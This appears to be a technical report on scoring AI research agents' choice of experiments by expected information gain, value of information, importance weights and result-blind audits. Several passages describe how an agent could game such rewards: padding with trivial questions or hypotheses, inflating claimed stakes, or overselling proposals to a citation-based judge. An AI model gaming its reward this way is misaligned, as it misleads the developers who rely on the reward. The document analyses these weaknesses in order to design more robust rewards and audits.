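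Suppose the developers think there is a 25% chance that the instrument is broken. They can score the test as 0.75 × 0.531 − 0.25 × 0.737 = 0.214 bits. A dependable test that is right 80% of the time has an EIG of 0.278 bits, so it becomes the better choice, although ordinary EIG ranks it well below the first test. If the chance of a broken instrument exceeds 42%, the first test's score is negative and the agent should not run it.

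This repair makes the choice more cautious without improving the interpretation. If the agent runs the test anyway, the scorer still moves to 0.9 or 0.1. The repair also requires the developers to anticipate the fault and estimate its probability. When nobody can name an alternative, Catanach and Das suggest calculating how quickly the score falls as the model changes slightly. This calculation is unlikely to reveal a large error. They demonstrate their measures on a simple spring system and a model of an F-16 aircraft, whose linear equations make the calculations tractable.

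If the developers can describe the fault, they can also add it to the scorer's hypothesis set. Suppose the scorer assigns a 10% probability to the instrument being broken, and then ten readings split five to five. The probability that the instrument is broken rises to 95%, and further runs earn almost no reward. Without this hypothesis, the scorer would be back at a probability of 0.5 for the hypothesis being tested and would award 0.531 bits for an eleventh run.

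Catanach and Das propose a separate measure, expected discriminatory information, for experiments that expose faults. It measures how well an experiment could distinguish the working model from an alternative. A laboratory example is a positive control, a test of a compound already known to kill the bacterium. The control reveals nothing about the new compound, so its ordinary EIG is zero. But if the control comes out negative several times, the instrument is probably broken.

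### Trusting each result less

A scorer can update less on every result to limit the damage from faults nobody has listed. Generalised Bayesian inference replaces the outcome model's probability in Bayes' rule with exp(−ω · loss), where the loss measures how badly a hypothesis fits the result and ω controls how much the result counts. Barlas and colleagues extend this method to the choice of experiments.

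In the simplest case, this means raising the outcome model's probabilities to the power ω. When ω is 0.5, a positive result on the 0.9/0.1 test raises the belief from 0.5 to 0.75 instead of 0.9. The table shows the average change in log score after one run:

| ω | If the test works | If the test is noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Bayes' rule) | +0.531 | −0.737 |
| 0.5 | +0.426 | −0.208 |
| 0.25 | +0.263 | −0.054 |

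Halving ω gives up a fifth of the benefit and avoids nearly three-quarters of the harm. But developers have to choose ω before they have any data, and Barlas and colleagues note that there are few methods for choosing it.

Their own method mainly uses a loss that depends on how far a measurement lies from what the model expected. The weight on a measurement is

ω / √(1 + (y − γ)² / c²)

where γ is the expected value and c sets how quickly the weight falls. A measurement exactly where the model expected it gets the full weight, and one at a distance of 3c gets about a third. The method also changes the reward, which the researchers call Gibbs EIG. Results that the scorer would distrust when updating also count for less when it chooses an experiment.

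Barlas and colleagues illustrate this with a task where the experimenter must locate two sources by measuring signal strength at points on a map. When the model was correct, both ordinary design and their method concentrated measurements around the sources. When some measurements were corrupted, ordinary design explored poorly and found neither source, while their method found both. They report that, across their experiments, the method can match ordinary design when the model is right and tends to do better when it is wrong.

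The experiments cover outliers and wrong assumptions about noise, but not missing hypotheses. The distance-based weights would not help with the broken instrument either, because a reading that is either positive or negative can't be an outlier. Distrusting results that are far from expectation can also lead researchers to dismiss a discovery, since a strange measurement may be real rather than the result of a faulty sensor.

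### Preparing for the worst case

Maximin design gives another justification for weaker updates. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of experiment as a game. The experimenter chooses a method for picking designs, and an imaginary opponent then changes the data-generating process to make the experiments as uninformative as possible. A budget, ρ, limits the KL divergence between the changed process and the experimenter's model. The experimenter looks for the method that gives the most information against this opponent.

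Abdulsamad and colleagues prove that the solution replaces EIG with Sibson's α-mutual information, where α is between 0 and 1 and depends on the budget. The matching update raises the outcome model's probabilities to the power α, as in the simplest form of generalised Bayesian inference. The score becomes ordinary EIG as α approaches 1 and falls to zero for every experiment as α approaches 0.

For the 0.9/0.1 test at a prior of 0.5, the score falls from 0.531 bits to 0.322 when α is 0.5. Caution can also change the order of two experiments:

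| | Positive if true | Positive if false | EIG (bits) | Score at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 86% | 14% | 0.416 | 0.240 |
| Test B | 60% | 0% | 0.396 | 0.293 |

Test B gets the better cautious score because the opponent can't give any probability to a result that has zero probability under the original model. Doing so would make the KL divergence infinite, which exceeds any budget. The higher score is reasonable if test B really never gives a false positive. But if the 0% false positive rate is wrong, maximin design leads the agent to choose the test with the faulty model. Developers can guard against this by never setting a probability to exactly zero.

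The budget is also hard to choose. Guarding against the possibility that the 0.9/0.1 test is pure noise requires a ρ of at least 0.737 bits, equal to the loss in the broken-instrument example. With that budget, the guaranteed gain from the test is zero, so the method gives no reason to run it. Abdulsamad and colleagues describe choosing α as a modelling decision, like choosing a prior. In most realistic problems, the score also needs nested Monte Carlo estimates. To control the estimation error, the researchers draw designs at random from a distribution and optimise a lower bound that holds with high probability.

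### Measuring where the answer will be used

These repairs limit the scoring errors a wrong model can cause. Tang and colleagues instead choose data to make a wrong model's predictions as good as possible.

Suppose an agent studies how a response y depends on a dose x between 0 and 1. The true relationship is y = x², but the model allows only straight lines. High-EIG designs tend to put the measurements at the two ends, where they are most informative about the slope. Ignoring noise, the fitted line is then y = x, which is right at both ends and too high between them. Its average squared error over the range is 1/30. Measurements spread evenly over the range would give the line y = x − 1/6, with an average squared error of 1/180. The higher-EIG design produces six times the error, and the agent has no measurement in the middle to show that the line is wrong.

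Tang and colleagues split a model's average squared error into three parts. If f* is the truth, f̄ is the best prediction the model can make and f̂ is the prediction after fitting it to data, the error is

average of (f̄ − f*)² + average of (f̂ − f̄)² + 2 × average of (f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄)

The first part, 1/180 in the straight-line example, comes from the model's limits, and no choice of data can reduce it. The second, 5/180, comes from fitting the model imperfectly. The last part depends on whether the two errors point the same way, and is zero here.

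In more complicated models, it need not be. Suppose the truth is 10 and the model's best possible prediction is 12. If the fitted model predicts 13, the squared error is 4 + 1 + 4 = 9. If it predicts 11, the squared error is 4 + 1 − 4 = 1. Tang and colleagues call data "de-amplifying" if they push the fit in a direction that offsets the model's limits. Their method, R-IDeA, scores designs on de-amplification, information, and how closely they represent the conditions in which people will use the model. They report that it predicts better than methods that consider information alone, representativeness alone, or just those two together.

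To use R-IDeA, developers need to know where the model's predictions will matter, and they have to estimate the direction of the model's error without knowing the truth. The first requirement is reasonable for a drug that doctors will give at known doses, but a research agent often doesn't know where its findings will apply. Even when developers can meet both requirements, R-IDeA only improves the data. Barlas and colleagues point out that the update remains as sensitive to a wrong model as before.

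### Adding hypotheses along the way

None of these methods can find an explanation that nobody has listed. The simplest precaution is to add a hypothesis that stands for "something else". In the DNA example, the scorer could give it a prior of 10% and treat every result as equally likely under it. Its probability would rise to 24% after one pair of negative tests, 46% after two and 70% after three. This would indicate that the list was probably incomplete, but not which experiment to run next.

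Kevin Murphy's *Model Discovery Agent* describes a system of the same name that uses a language model to propose new models when the existing ones predict poorly. The system keeps a list of candidate models, each with a probability, and runs the experiment on which their predictions disagree most, using disagreement as an approximation to EIG. It then checks how well the current best model predicted the result. If the error is too large, the language model reads the data and the existing candidates and proposes new ones. The system fits these to all the data so far, recalculates the probabilities and keeps the best. Numerical routines do all the fitting and probability calculations, so the language model supplies only the proposals.

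In the DNA example, two negative results would probably trigger such a check. If the language model then proposed DNA damage and the system began with equal weights, the new explanation would immediately have a probability of 82%. This is quick, but it gives the explanation full credit for fitting the results that prompted it, so only new experiments can test it independently.

Murphy tested the system on simulated chemical reactions, where it had to find the formula for the reaction rate. It started with three measurements, nine standard formulas and up to 12 proposals from the language model, then chose 22 more measurements. In one example, poor predictions triggered new proposals at steps 6 and 15, and the error fell sharply once the system adopted a formula from the second batch.

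Over the whole benchmark, the system needed fewer measurements than an earlier system, LLM-AutoSciLab, to predict equally well. The comparison includes only the 115 of 171 attempted runs in which LLM-AutoSciLab could be scored at every stage. The two systems also fit their formulas differently, so the comparison does not show how much the added hypotheses contributed.

Murphy scores only the system's predictions, which can be good even when its explanation is wrong. In one of three reactions he shows in detail, the system found the true formula. In another, it added three unnecessary factors to the true formula but still predicted well enough to pass. In the third, it chose the wrong formula after 15 measurements and failed, while LLM-AutoSciLab predicted accurately.

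Another of Murphy's tests separates the two kinds of damage a wrong model can do. The system had to predict how simulated neurons respond to electrical pulses. The neurons' hidden channels open and close partly at random. Murphy gave four versions of the system the same candidate models and results from the same well-chosen experiments, so they differed only in how they interpreted the data. The versions that allowed for random behaviour in the channels predicted much better than those that treated the channels as deterministic. For one neuron, a version that allowed for randomness had an error of 0.38 and one that didn't had an error of 7.41, though the two also used different fitting methods.

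*Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) describes a similar system, in which a language model proposes new formulas between experiments. The system fixes the type of noise in advance for each task, for example as a bell curve. It can therefore add a missing explanation but can't correct a wrong assumption about the noise.

Both systems use information gain to guide a search, not as a reward for training. If developers trained an agent on EIG and let it add hypotheses, it could increase its reward by adding more of them. With two equally likely hypotheses, the expected total reward is at most 1 bit. If the agent adds 14 more and the scorer assigns all 16 the same probability, the limit rises to 4 bits, even if every addition is nonsense. A separate model would have to assign a probability to each new hypothesis, and its errors would become part of the reward.

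## Value of information and the importance of the question

An agent that can add hypotheses can also add new questions, and expected information gain (EIG) doesn't measure whether anybody needs the answers. Suppose a laboratory is about to throw away a plate of bacteria. The number of colonies on it is equally likely to be odd or even, and counting them would show which. The count has an EIG of 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no question, but nobody will do anything differently as a result. The trivial fact here is itself the hypothesis, unlike the result of the unrelated coin toss.

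Suppose a new treatment works with probability 0.1. Giving it to a patient gains 100 units if it works and loses 20 if it does not. A perfect test of the treatment has an EIG of 0.469 bits, less than half that of the colony count. Without the test, giving the treatment would average 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 20 = −8 units, so doctors should withhold it and get 0. With the test, they can give it only if it works, for an average of 0.1 × 100 = 10 units. The test is therefore worth 10 units and the colony count is worth nothing, so EIG and value of information rank the two studies in opposite orders.

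An agent that counts the colonies on a hundred plates earns 100 bits, about 213 times the reward for testing the treatment. Carrying the posterior forward does not prevent this, because each plate is a new question. Dividing the reward by the cost of the experiment makes the problem worse, since trivial facts are usually cheap to settle.

### The value of an experiment to a decision

In 1966, Ronald Howard, an engineer who helped found decision analysis, argued that a measure built only from probabilities, such as Shannon's, can't show how much an uncertainty matters to someone with a decision to make. If losing all your assets in the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally probable, he wrote, then learning of either provides the same amount of information by Shannon's measure. Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted his paper in *Readings on the Principles and Applications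 of Decision Analysis*.

The alternative to expected information gain is the value of information, the expected improvement in a decision from seeing an experiment's outcome first. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, list the inputs: the possible actions, states of the world, experiments and outcomes, with a probability for each state and outcome and a utility for each combination. For each possible outcome of an experiment, the decision maker finds the action that would be best after seeing it, then averages the expected utilities of these actions over the outcomes.

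Let u(a, h) be the value of taking action a if hypothesis h is true. Then

value of deciding now = max_a Σ_h p(h) · u(a, h)

value of deciding with perfect information = Σ_h p(h) · max_a u(a, h)

value of deciding after experiment x = Σ_y p(y | x) · max_a Σ_h p(h | x, y) · u(a, h)

The expected value of perfect information is the second line minus the first. The expected value of sample information, which applies to a real experiment with errors, is the third line minus the first. Neither can be negative by the decision maker's own probabilities, because the decision maker can always ignore the result. Like EIG, the value of information is fixed before the experiment runs, so a reward based on it would not depend on the result.

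Suppose doctors can run the 0.9/0.1 test on the treatment. A positive result, which has a probability of 0.18, raises the probability that the treatment works from 0.1 to 0.5. Giving it then averages 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 20 = 40 units. A negative result leaves the decision as it was, so the test is worth 0.18 × 40 = 7.2 units. If it costs 3 units, the net value is 4.2, and if it costs 8, nobody should run it. The EIG of 0.211 bits offers no such stopping point, because bits and costs are in different units. (Subtracting the cost in this way assumes that the decision maker cares only about the average. Raiffa and Schlaifer's utilities cover the experiment as well as the action, so their method also handles people who dislike risk.)

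The table compares several experiments:

| Experiment | EIG (bits) | Value (units) |
|---|---|---|
| Count the colonies on a discarded plate | 1.000 | 0 |
| Perfect test of the treatment | 0.469 | 10.0 |
| Test positive 90% of the time if it works, 10% if not | 0.211 | 7.2 |
| Test positive 50% of the time if it works, never if not | 0.186 | 5.0 |
| Test positive 90% of the time if it works, 15% if not | 0.173 | 6.3 |
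| Test positive 60% of the time if it works, 40% if not | 0.011 | 0 |

The two measures can rank tests differently even when the tests address the same question. The test that never gives a false positive has a higher EIG than the 90%/15% test but a lower value, because it misses half of all working treatments. Missing a working treatment forgoes 100 units, while giving a useless one loses only 20.

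The last test has no value because it cannot change the decision. Doctors should give the treatment only if its probability of working is above 1/6 (about 0.167), and a positive result raises that probability only to 0.143. But two positive results would raise it to 0.2, so running the test twice is worth 0.72 units. An agent rewarded for the value of one test at a time would never run the first. EIG is positive for both tests, which makes it easier to use as a training signal when evidence builds up slowly.

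### What a clairvoyant would be worth

Howard used a contract auction to show how much the value of information can differ from the amount of uncertainty. A company must bid for a job without knowing its own cost or the lowest competing bid. Its cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the lowest competing bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. The lowest bid wins. The company's best bid is 5/4, which gives an average profit of 27/96.

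Howard then imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal either number:

| What the company knows before bidding | Average profit | Value of knowing it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither number | 27/96 | – |
| Its own cost | 28/96 | 1/96 |
| The lowest competing bid | 54/96 | 27/96 |
| Both | 56/96 | 29/96 |

Knowing the competing bid is worth 27 times as much as knowing the cost, although the bid's range is only twice as wide. The company can use the competing bid to decide whether to win the contract, whereas knowing its own cost only helps it avoid unprofitable bids. These values assume perfect information, so they are upper limits on what any real investigation is worth. The company should therefore pay accountants no more than 1/96 to study its costs.

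The difference remains even when the amount of information is the same. Learning which half of its range the company's cost falls in provides exactly 1 bit, and so does learning this about the competing bid. By the same calculation, the bit about the cost is worth 0.75/96 and the bit about the competing bid is worth 3/96.

Knowing both numbers is also worth more than the sum of their separate values (29/96 rather than 28/96), even though the numbers are independent. The EIGs of two independent unknowns can be added, so developers can score experiments on them one at a time. If they use value of information instead, they may have to score whole programmes of research.

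### The decision behind expected information gain

*Uncertainty, Information, and Sequential Experiments* (DeGroot, 1962) connects expected information gain with the value of information. DeGroot lets any non-negative function of a probability distribution measure uncertainty, and defines the information in an experiment as the expected fall in that function. He suggests choosing the function to suit how the experimenter will use the knowledge. If the available actions and their losses are known, they determine the function.

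For the treatment, the natural measure of uncertainty is the average amount that doctors lose by not knowing whether it works. If it works with probability p, withholding it loses 100p units on average and giving it loses 20(1 − p), so the measure is the smaller of the two. It is 10 units at both p = 0.1 and p = 0.5, and peaks at 16.7 units at p = 1/6. Entropy peaks at p = 0.5, so EIG gives the highest reward for testing treatments that are as likely to work as not, while doctors would gain most from testing those with about a one in six chance of working.

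Entropy is the right measure for someone whose only decision is which probabilities to state, and whose payoff is the log score. If that person believes p(h) and states q(h), the average score is

Σ p(h) · log₂ q(h)

The average score is highest when q = p, where it equals −H(h), the negative entropy. An experiment raises the best average score from minus the prior entropy to minus the average posterior entropy, and this increase is the EIG.

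Huan and colleagues describe an argument for the log score by the statistician José-Miguel Bernardo, who in 1979 treated scientific inference as a decision about which probability distribution to report. He required the score to be proper. He also required it to be local, meaning that it depends only on the probability given to the true value. Those two requirements lead to the logarithm. The Brier score is proper too, but with three or more hypotheses it also depends on how the forecaster divided the remaining probability among the wrong answers.

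*Changes in Utility as Information* cites DeGroot for the converse result, that every suitably regular convex function of beliefs is the best achievable payoff in some decision problem. Choosing a measure of information therefore amounts to choosing a decision problem, even if nobody has one in mind. Using EIG implies a judgement that all questions are equally important. The implied decision maker loses as much by misjudging the colony count as by misjudging the treatment to the same degree.

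### Choosing health research

Health economists use value of information to help decide which clinical studies deserve public money. They start with a decision, such as whether a health service should adopt a new treatment, and build a model of what each option would cost and how much health it would produce. They usually measure health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. They then convert QALYs into money at a fixed rate, so that each option has a single net benefit.

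Suppose the new treatment costs £20 more per patient than the standard one. If it works, it adds 0.006 QALYs, or about two days of full health. At £20,000 per QALY, that is worth £120, for a net gain of £100. If it does not work, the loss is £20. These are the figures from the earlier example, with pounds in place of units.

A real model has dozens of uncertain inputs, including side effects, relapse rates and hospital costs. The analysts draw thousands of plausible sets of inputs and calculate the net benefit of each option for every set. They average the net benefit of the best option in each set, then subtract the average net benefit of the option that is best on average. The result is the value of perfect information per patient, £10 in this example. If 50,000 patients a year will face the choice for ten years, the total is £5 million before discounting later years.

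If every possible study would cost more than that, the health service should decide on the existing evidence. Otherwise, the analysts estimate the value of particular studies. A trial as accurate as the 0.9/0.1 test would be worth £7.20 per patient, or £3.6 million in all. If it costs £2 million, its net value is £1.6 million.

That figure assumes that the result arrives immediately. If the trial takes four years and patients get the standard treatment in the meantime, only 300,000 patients can benefit. The value falls to £2.16 million, which barely covers the cost. If also only half of doctors follow the result, the value falls to £1.08 million and the trial costs more than it is worth. Analysts have to guess how long the trial will take and how many doctors will follow the result, as well as how long it will be before a better treatment replaces both options.

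The exchange rate matters just as much. At £10,000 per QALY, a working treatment gains only £40, and perfect information is worth £4 per patient instead of £10. The easier part of setting the rate is keeping it consistent. A paper on nuclear plant design in Howard and Matheson's collection shows that using the same monetary value of life throughout a design produces the highest level of safety. By the same reasoning, a funder that values a QALY differently across studies will get less health for its money.

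The question of who may set the rate is harder. In another of the papers, on decisions that involve a risk of death, Howard argues that only the person at risk, or an agent they appoint, may ethically use his methods to value that risk. A public funder that applies one rate to every patient departs from this principle, though it is hard to see how else it could allocate a shared budget.

The model can also leave something out, such as a rare side effect, in which case further research into side effects appears to have no value. Raiffa and Schlaifer accept that formal analysis starts only after somebody has chosen the options worth considering, a step they call "purely intuitive". If an analyst leaves out a cheap old drug that doctors could prescribe, the study's calculated value will apply to a different decision from the one doctors face.

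Experts can differ enormously in their estimates of what is at stake, even when they have money at risk. In a paper in the same collection, three oil industry analysts, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, examine the 1969 sale of drilling rights on Alaska's North Slope. The winning bids totalled about $900 million, and the second-highest bids only $370 million. Two companies, Humble and Arco, both bid on 55 of the tracts, and Humble's bid ranged from 3% of Arco's to nearly 17 times as much. Bids also reflect strategy, so the companies' private estimates may have been closer than this. But because of the optimiser's curse, an agent that chose the research with the highest stated value would often choose research whose value had been overestimated.

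An agent can also easily inflate a value-based reward if it describes the stakes itself. In the treatment example, the value of a perfect test is the smaller of two amounts: the average gain missed by withholding the treatment and the average loss from giving it untested. If the agent claims that a working treatment gains 1,000 units instead of 100, the value rises only from 10 to 18, because giving the treatment untested now looks sensible. If it multiplies both the gain and the loss by ten, the value rises to 100. EIG, at least, cannot exceed 1 bit for a yes-or-no question, whatever the agent claims.

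### When no decision is named

Much of science has no decision for an analyst to put into the formula. A physicist measuring the mass of a particle, for example, is not choosing between treatments. Developers who want to reward such research for its importance need another way to estimate that importance.

People can name the quantity that matters, and the reward can then count only information about that quantity. Huan and colleagues write this as the expected information gain (EIG) in Z, where Z is some function of the model's unknowns. The calculation averages over everything else as nuisance parameters and gives no reward for learning about them. If Z is whether the treatment works, counting colonies on any number of plates earns no reward. The EIG in Z can never exceed the EIG in all the unknowns, so naming a target can lower the reward but never raise it.

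Rewarding only information about a chosen target Z is probably the most practical protection against padding, but whoever writes the target must then judge what matters. If Z is whether a compound slows bacteria in a dish, an agent can collect the full reward without learning whether the compound helps patients. Hardly any laboratory experiment would earn much if Z were whether it helps patients. With a narrow target, the agent also earns nothing for learning something valuable that the target's writer did not think of.

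To reward more than one target, developers could multiply the bits from each question by a weight for its importance and add up the results. For the treatment test to outrank a hundred colony counts, it would need more than 213 times the weight of a single count. Few people could say whether 213 is too high or too low. An agent that can write its own questions will also look for the easiest one that qualifies for a high weight. If cancer research has a high weight, for example, the agent can qualify by asking whether the number of tumour cells on a slide is odd or even.

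For numerical unknowns, Huan and colleagues describe a squared-error reward, with a table of weights that sets how much an error in each unknown matters. Suitable weights depend on the units. If a laboratory switches from grams to milligrams and keeps the same weights, errors in mass count a million times as much. EIG avoids this problem because rescaling or relabeling the unknowns does not change it.

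Developers can also define importance by what the knowledge would help to predict. The reward for an experiment is then its EIG about the outcome of another experiment that nobody has run yet. Suppose the 0.9/0.1 test, at a prior of 0.5, is rewarded for information about a second run of the same test. The two runs agree 82% of the time, so the reward is 0.320 bits, compared with 0.531 bits for information about the hypothesis. If the outcomes to predict are those of a list of future clinical trials, a colony count on a discarded plate gets zero reward because it doesn't help predict any of them.

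If an experiment is valued by how well its result predicts a list of future experiments, its value depends on what is on the list. An agent that writes its own list can include a recount of each plate, which the first count predicts perfectly. If people write the list instead, they have to foresee which results will matter, and a discovery that opens a new field may not help predict anything they included.

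### Learning importance from citations

Since 2025, researchers have also tried to train models to judge importance. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) define scientific taste as the ability to recognise and propose ideas with long-term impact, which they measure by citations. They made 720,341 pairs of papers from a set of 2.1 million. The papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had many more citations. They trained models to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts.

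The best model chose correctly in 82.7% of test pairs, compared with 69.7% before training and 81.6% for GPT-5.4. A choice counted as correct only if the model made it again when the order of the papers was reversed. The trained model did equally well on papers published after its training data ended, and it also predicted peer-review scores and online attention, so it has evidently learned something about what other scientists notice.

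Citations may not measure importance, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some influential papers attract few at first. Published abstracts usually describe the findings as well as the question, so the model may have learned which results attract citations. A research agent rewarded by this model could raise its score by promising a striking result or by describing the same experiment in more fashionable terms. The reward would still be result-blind in the narrow sense that it comes before the experiment, but it could favour agents that oversell their experiments.

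The researchers used a judge of this kind to reward ideas rather than experiments. A second model read a highly cited paper and proposed several follow-up ideas. A smaller version of the judge compared every pair of ideas, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. By majority vote, three large language models preferred the trained model's ideas to the untrained model's 81.5% of the time.

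Most of that improvement does not seem to come from citations. When the researchers repeated the training with a judge that had not been trained on citation data, the model still won 73.0% of the time. Language models did all the final judging, and nobody carried out any of the ideas. The experiment therefore shows that training can produce ideas that language models rate as promising, and that a citation-trained judge helps somewhat.

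### Whose taste

Citations pool the choices of thousands of scientists, who may disagree. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven researchers in quantum algorithms to compare pairs of research proposals. The proposals described the problem, methods, expected contributions and risks, but included nothing that became known later. Their system scored each proposal on six criteria, including novelty, generality and depth, and then learned how each researcher weighed them. Two of the researchers made opposite choices on some of the same pairs, so no single ranking could match both researchers' choices.

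The system started from a shared judge and adjusted it to each researcher using 15 of that person's comparisons. The test used ten more comparisons from each person and gave more weight to choices the person was confident about. The adjusted judge scored 0.693 out of 1 and the shared judge scored 0.680, a difference of about one comparison out of 70. This test therefore gives little evidence that 15 comparisons are enough to learn one person's taste.

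The choice of shared judge mattered more. Three other shared judges, given the same adjustment, scored 0.583, 0.644 and 0.667, with the 0.644 coming from Tong and colleagues' citation-trained judge. Developers who add a little expert feedback to an existing judge will therefore keep many of that judge's preferences, whatever their source. In Fan and colleagues' own system, the shared judge was trained on answers from a panel of language models rather than from physicists, and the models had been given the outcome of each line of research.

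Fan and colleagues also let 20 researchers from several fields explore proposals with the system. When the system and a language model given the same history ranked proposals differently, the researchers engaged more with the system's choice (opening, refining or adopting it) in 68% of the untied cases. Engagement is a reasonable test of a tool that helps people browse. But rewarding a research agent for it would encourage proposals that appeal to readers, who may not be able to tell an appealing question from an important one.

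### The case for plain expected information gain

Each of these methods makes the reward depend on someone's judgment of what is important, whereas plain EIG needs only a hypothesis set, a prior and an outcome model. Scientists who disagree about whether a question matters can often agree on how accurate a test is. Experimental results also eventually correct a mistaken probability, but they can't correct a mistaken importance weight.

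EIG also suits research done purely for knowledge, as Lindley intended, because it rewards evidence that has no use yet. In the treatment example, the 60%/40% test had no value because it could not change what doctors did. Suppose the treatment later becomes safer, so that giving it to someone it does not help loses 10 units instead of 20. Without a test, doctors should now give it, but a negative result from the same test would lead them to withhold it. The test is then worth 1.4 units, although its EIG is 0.011 bits in both cases.

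More generally, if adding noise to one experiment's results can imitate another experiment, the first has at least as high an EIG and is at least as good for every decision, whatever the stakes. Viteri and colleagues give a version for imperfect imitation. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, replacing an experiment with an imitation lowers the best average payoff by no more than the largest error in the imitated probabilities. Huan and colleagues describe a proposal that every measure of information should respect this ordering. Since EIG does, developers can use it to steer an agent away from noisier copies of a test without knowing how the result will be used.

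The value of information respects the ordering too, but it can give two tests the same value when one is strictly better. For the original decision about the treatment, the 60%/40% test was worth no more than a coin toss. An agent rewarded only for that decision would have no reason to prefer the test to the coin toss, or to keep any evidence that might help with a later decision.

But the ordering does not cover most choices between different questions. Neither a colony count nor a test of the treatment can be used to simulate the result of the other, so neither is better for every decision. EIG still ranks the count first because it weights the two questions equally. The case for plain EIG is therefore strongest when people have already chosen the question and the agent only has to find the best experiment for it.

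Registered reports divide the work similarly, with editors judging the question first. Developers could do the same by giving the agent a fixed list of questions and a separate budget of experiments for each. The agent could not pad the list, and nobody would have to state how many bits about a colony count equal one bit about a treatment. The budgets would still reflect a judgment of importance, but people could see and dispute it before the agent ran any experiments.

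## Learning from results without paying for them

Developers who reward an agent for its choice of experiment can still learn from the results. In a result-blind scheme, a result can change the scorer and the beliefs used to score the next experiment, but not the agent's reward for the experiment that produced it.

Some research funders work in a similar way. Li (2026), in *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings*, notes that the US National Institutes of Health asks investigators for yearly progress reports but generally sets each year's amount when it first makes the award. It uses the reports to decide whether to continue the funding. Funding therefore still depends partly on results, and an investigator who wants next year's money has a reason to make this year's report look good. A result-blind reward has the same weakness, because each result affects how much reward the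 agent can get from the next experiment.

### One research cycle

Suppose the agent proposes testing whether a compound slows a bacterium. Before the test, the scorer records its prior (0.5) and its outcome model (the 0.9/0.1 test), which give an EIG of 0.531 bits. The developers then store a cryptographic fingerprint of the record so they can detect any later change.

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an evaluation of an autonomous research system in which the researchers fixed their plan this way but later broke it. After seeing the results of three of the five planned runs, they changed the plan to count a pilot run whose result they already knew. The fingerprints didn't prevent this, but the original plan was on record, and the researchers reported the change as a deviation.

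The agent receives a reward of 0.531 bits once it has chosen the test, and nothing that happens later changes that amount. A program outside the agent's control copies the instrument's reading into a log. If the reading is positive, the scorer's belief rises to 0.9, and the reward for a second run would be 0.211 bits.

The developers also record each reading with the scorer's forecast. After enough experiments, they compare the two and correct the scorer if, say, the test is right only 80% of the time. They use the corrected scorer only for experiments the agent has not yet chosen. If they used it to revise earlier rewards, those rewards would depend on the agent's results again.

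### Comparing promised and realised gains

If the scorer's model is right, the average fall in entropy over many experiments should match the average EIG. The fall varies widely between experiments, so the audit needs many of them. For the 0.9/0.1 test at a prior of 0.05, the EIG is 0.115 bits, and the average fall over 100 tests has a standard error of 0.03 bits. That is precise enough to detect that the tests gave no information, but barely enough to detect that they gave half as much as predicted.

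Augenblick and Rabin (2019) offer a similar audit in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*. They measure the uncertainty of a belief p as p(1 − p), and its movement as the sum of its squared changes. They prove that expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty for anyone who updates by Bayes' rule. An auditor can therefore detect beliefs that move too much, even without knowing the truth. In forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events by over 3,000 people, beliefs moved 20% more than uncertainty fell.

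Augenblick and Rabin recommend the test only when the total movement is at least 3. A yes-or-no question at even odds starts with an uncertainty of 0.25, so a scorer that updates correctly would need to settle about 12 such questions to reach that total.

In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of audit to five frontier language models. The models chose batches of experiments from seven datasets in fields such as protein engineering and catalysis. Another model inferred their beliefs from their written reasoning. These inferred beliefs changed too much, especially after the first batch.

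The researchers had to correct for measurement noise, which can make a rational model appear to overreact. If a model's belief stays at 0.7 but each measurement comes out as 0.6 or 0.8 at random, the measured movement averages 0.02 per step instead of zero.

The models mentioned exploring in 92% of their reasoning traces, but how strongly a trace expressed that intention did not correlate with how novel the chosen experiments were. Developers should therefore audit how much the experiments reveal, not the agent's stated intentions. Removing earlier results from the prompt restored exploration, which is some reason to have a separate scorer track the results instead of relying on the agent's context.

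An audit has to compare the model with reality. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) reports that a neural network's quick predictions of information gain closely match an exact calculation. Both methods assume the same model of cognition, so the match shows that the quick method is accurate but doesn't show whether the model itself is accurate.

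### Repeats and known answers

The broken instrument from the earlier example, believed to be 90% reliable but producing pure noise, can pass these audits. At a prior of 0.5, half its readings are positive and the realised gain equals the EIG, just as the scorer predicts. Augenblick and Rabin's test can't expose the fault either, because it can't detect errors in movements that start from 0.5.

The fault would be easier to notice at a prior of 0.05, because the scorer would expect 14% of readings to be positive, but about 50% would be. But EIG steers the agent towards questions with priors near 0.5, where the frequency of positive readings is least useful for detecting the fault.

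Repeating the experiment on the same compound exposes the fault, because the results agree 50% of the time instead of 82%. The 82% is 0.9² + 0.1² whether or not the compound works, so this check doesn't depend on the prior. Comparing the predicted and actual gain also exposes the fault. In the second run, the scorer predicts that entropy will fall by 0.211 bits, but noise raises it by 0.08 bits on average.

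With 20 pairs, developers could flag the instrument if seven or more disagree. This would catch a pure-noise instrument 94% of the time and wrongly flag a working one about 5% of the time. Smaller faults take more runs to detect, as this table shows for a test that the scorer believes is 90% accurate:

| Real accuracy | Repeats that agree | Runs needed, in repeated pairs | Runs needed on known answers |
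|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 40 | 12 |
| 73% | 61% | 90 | 50 |
| 80% | 68% | 200 | 130 |
| 85% | 75% | 650 | 470 |

These approximate figures allow a 5% chance of missing the fault and a 5% chance of a false alarm. A research agent will rarely use one instrument 650 times, so developers may have to pool different kinds of test. Overestimates for some kinds could then hide underestimates for others.

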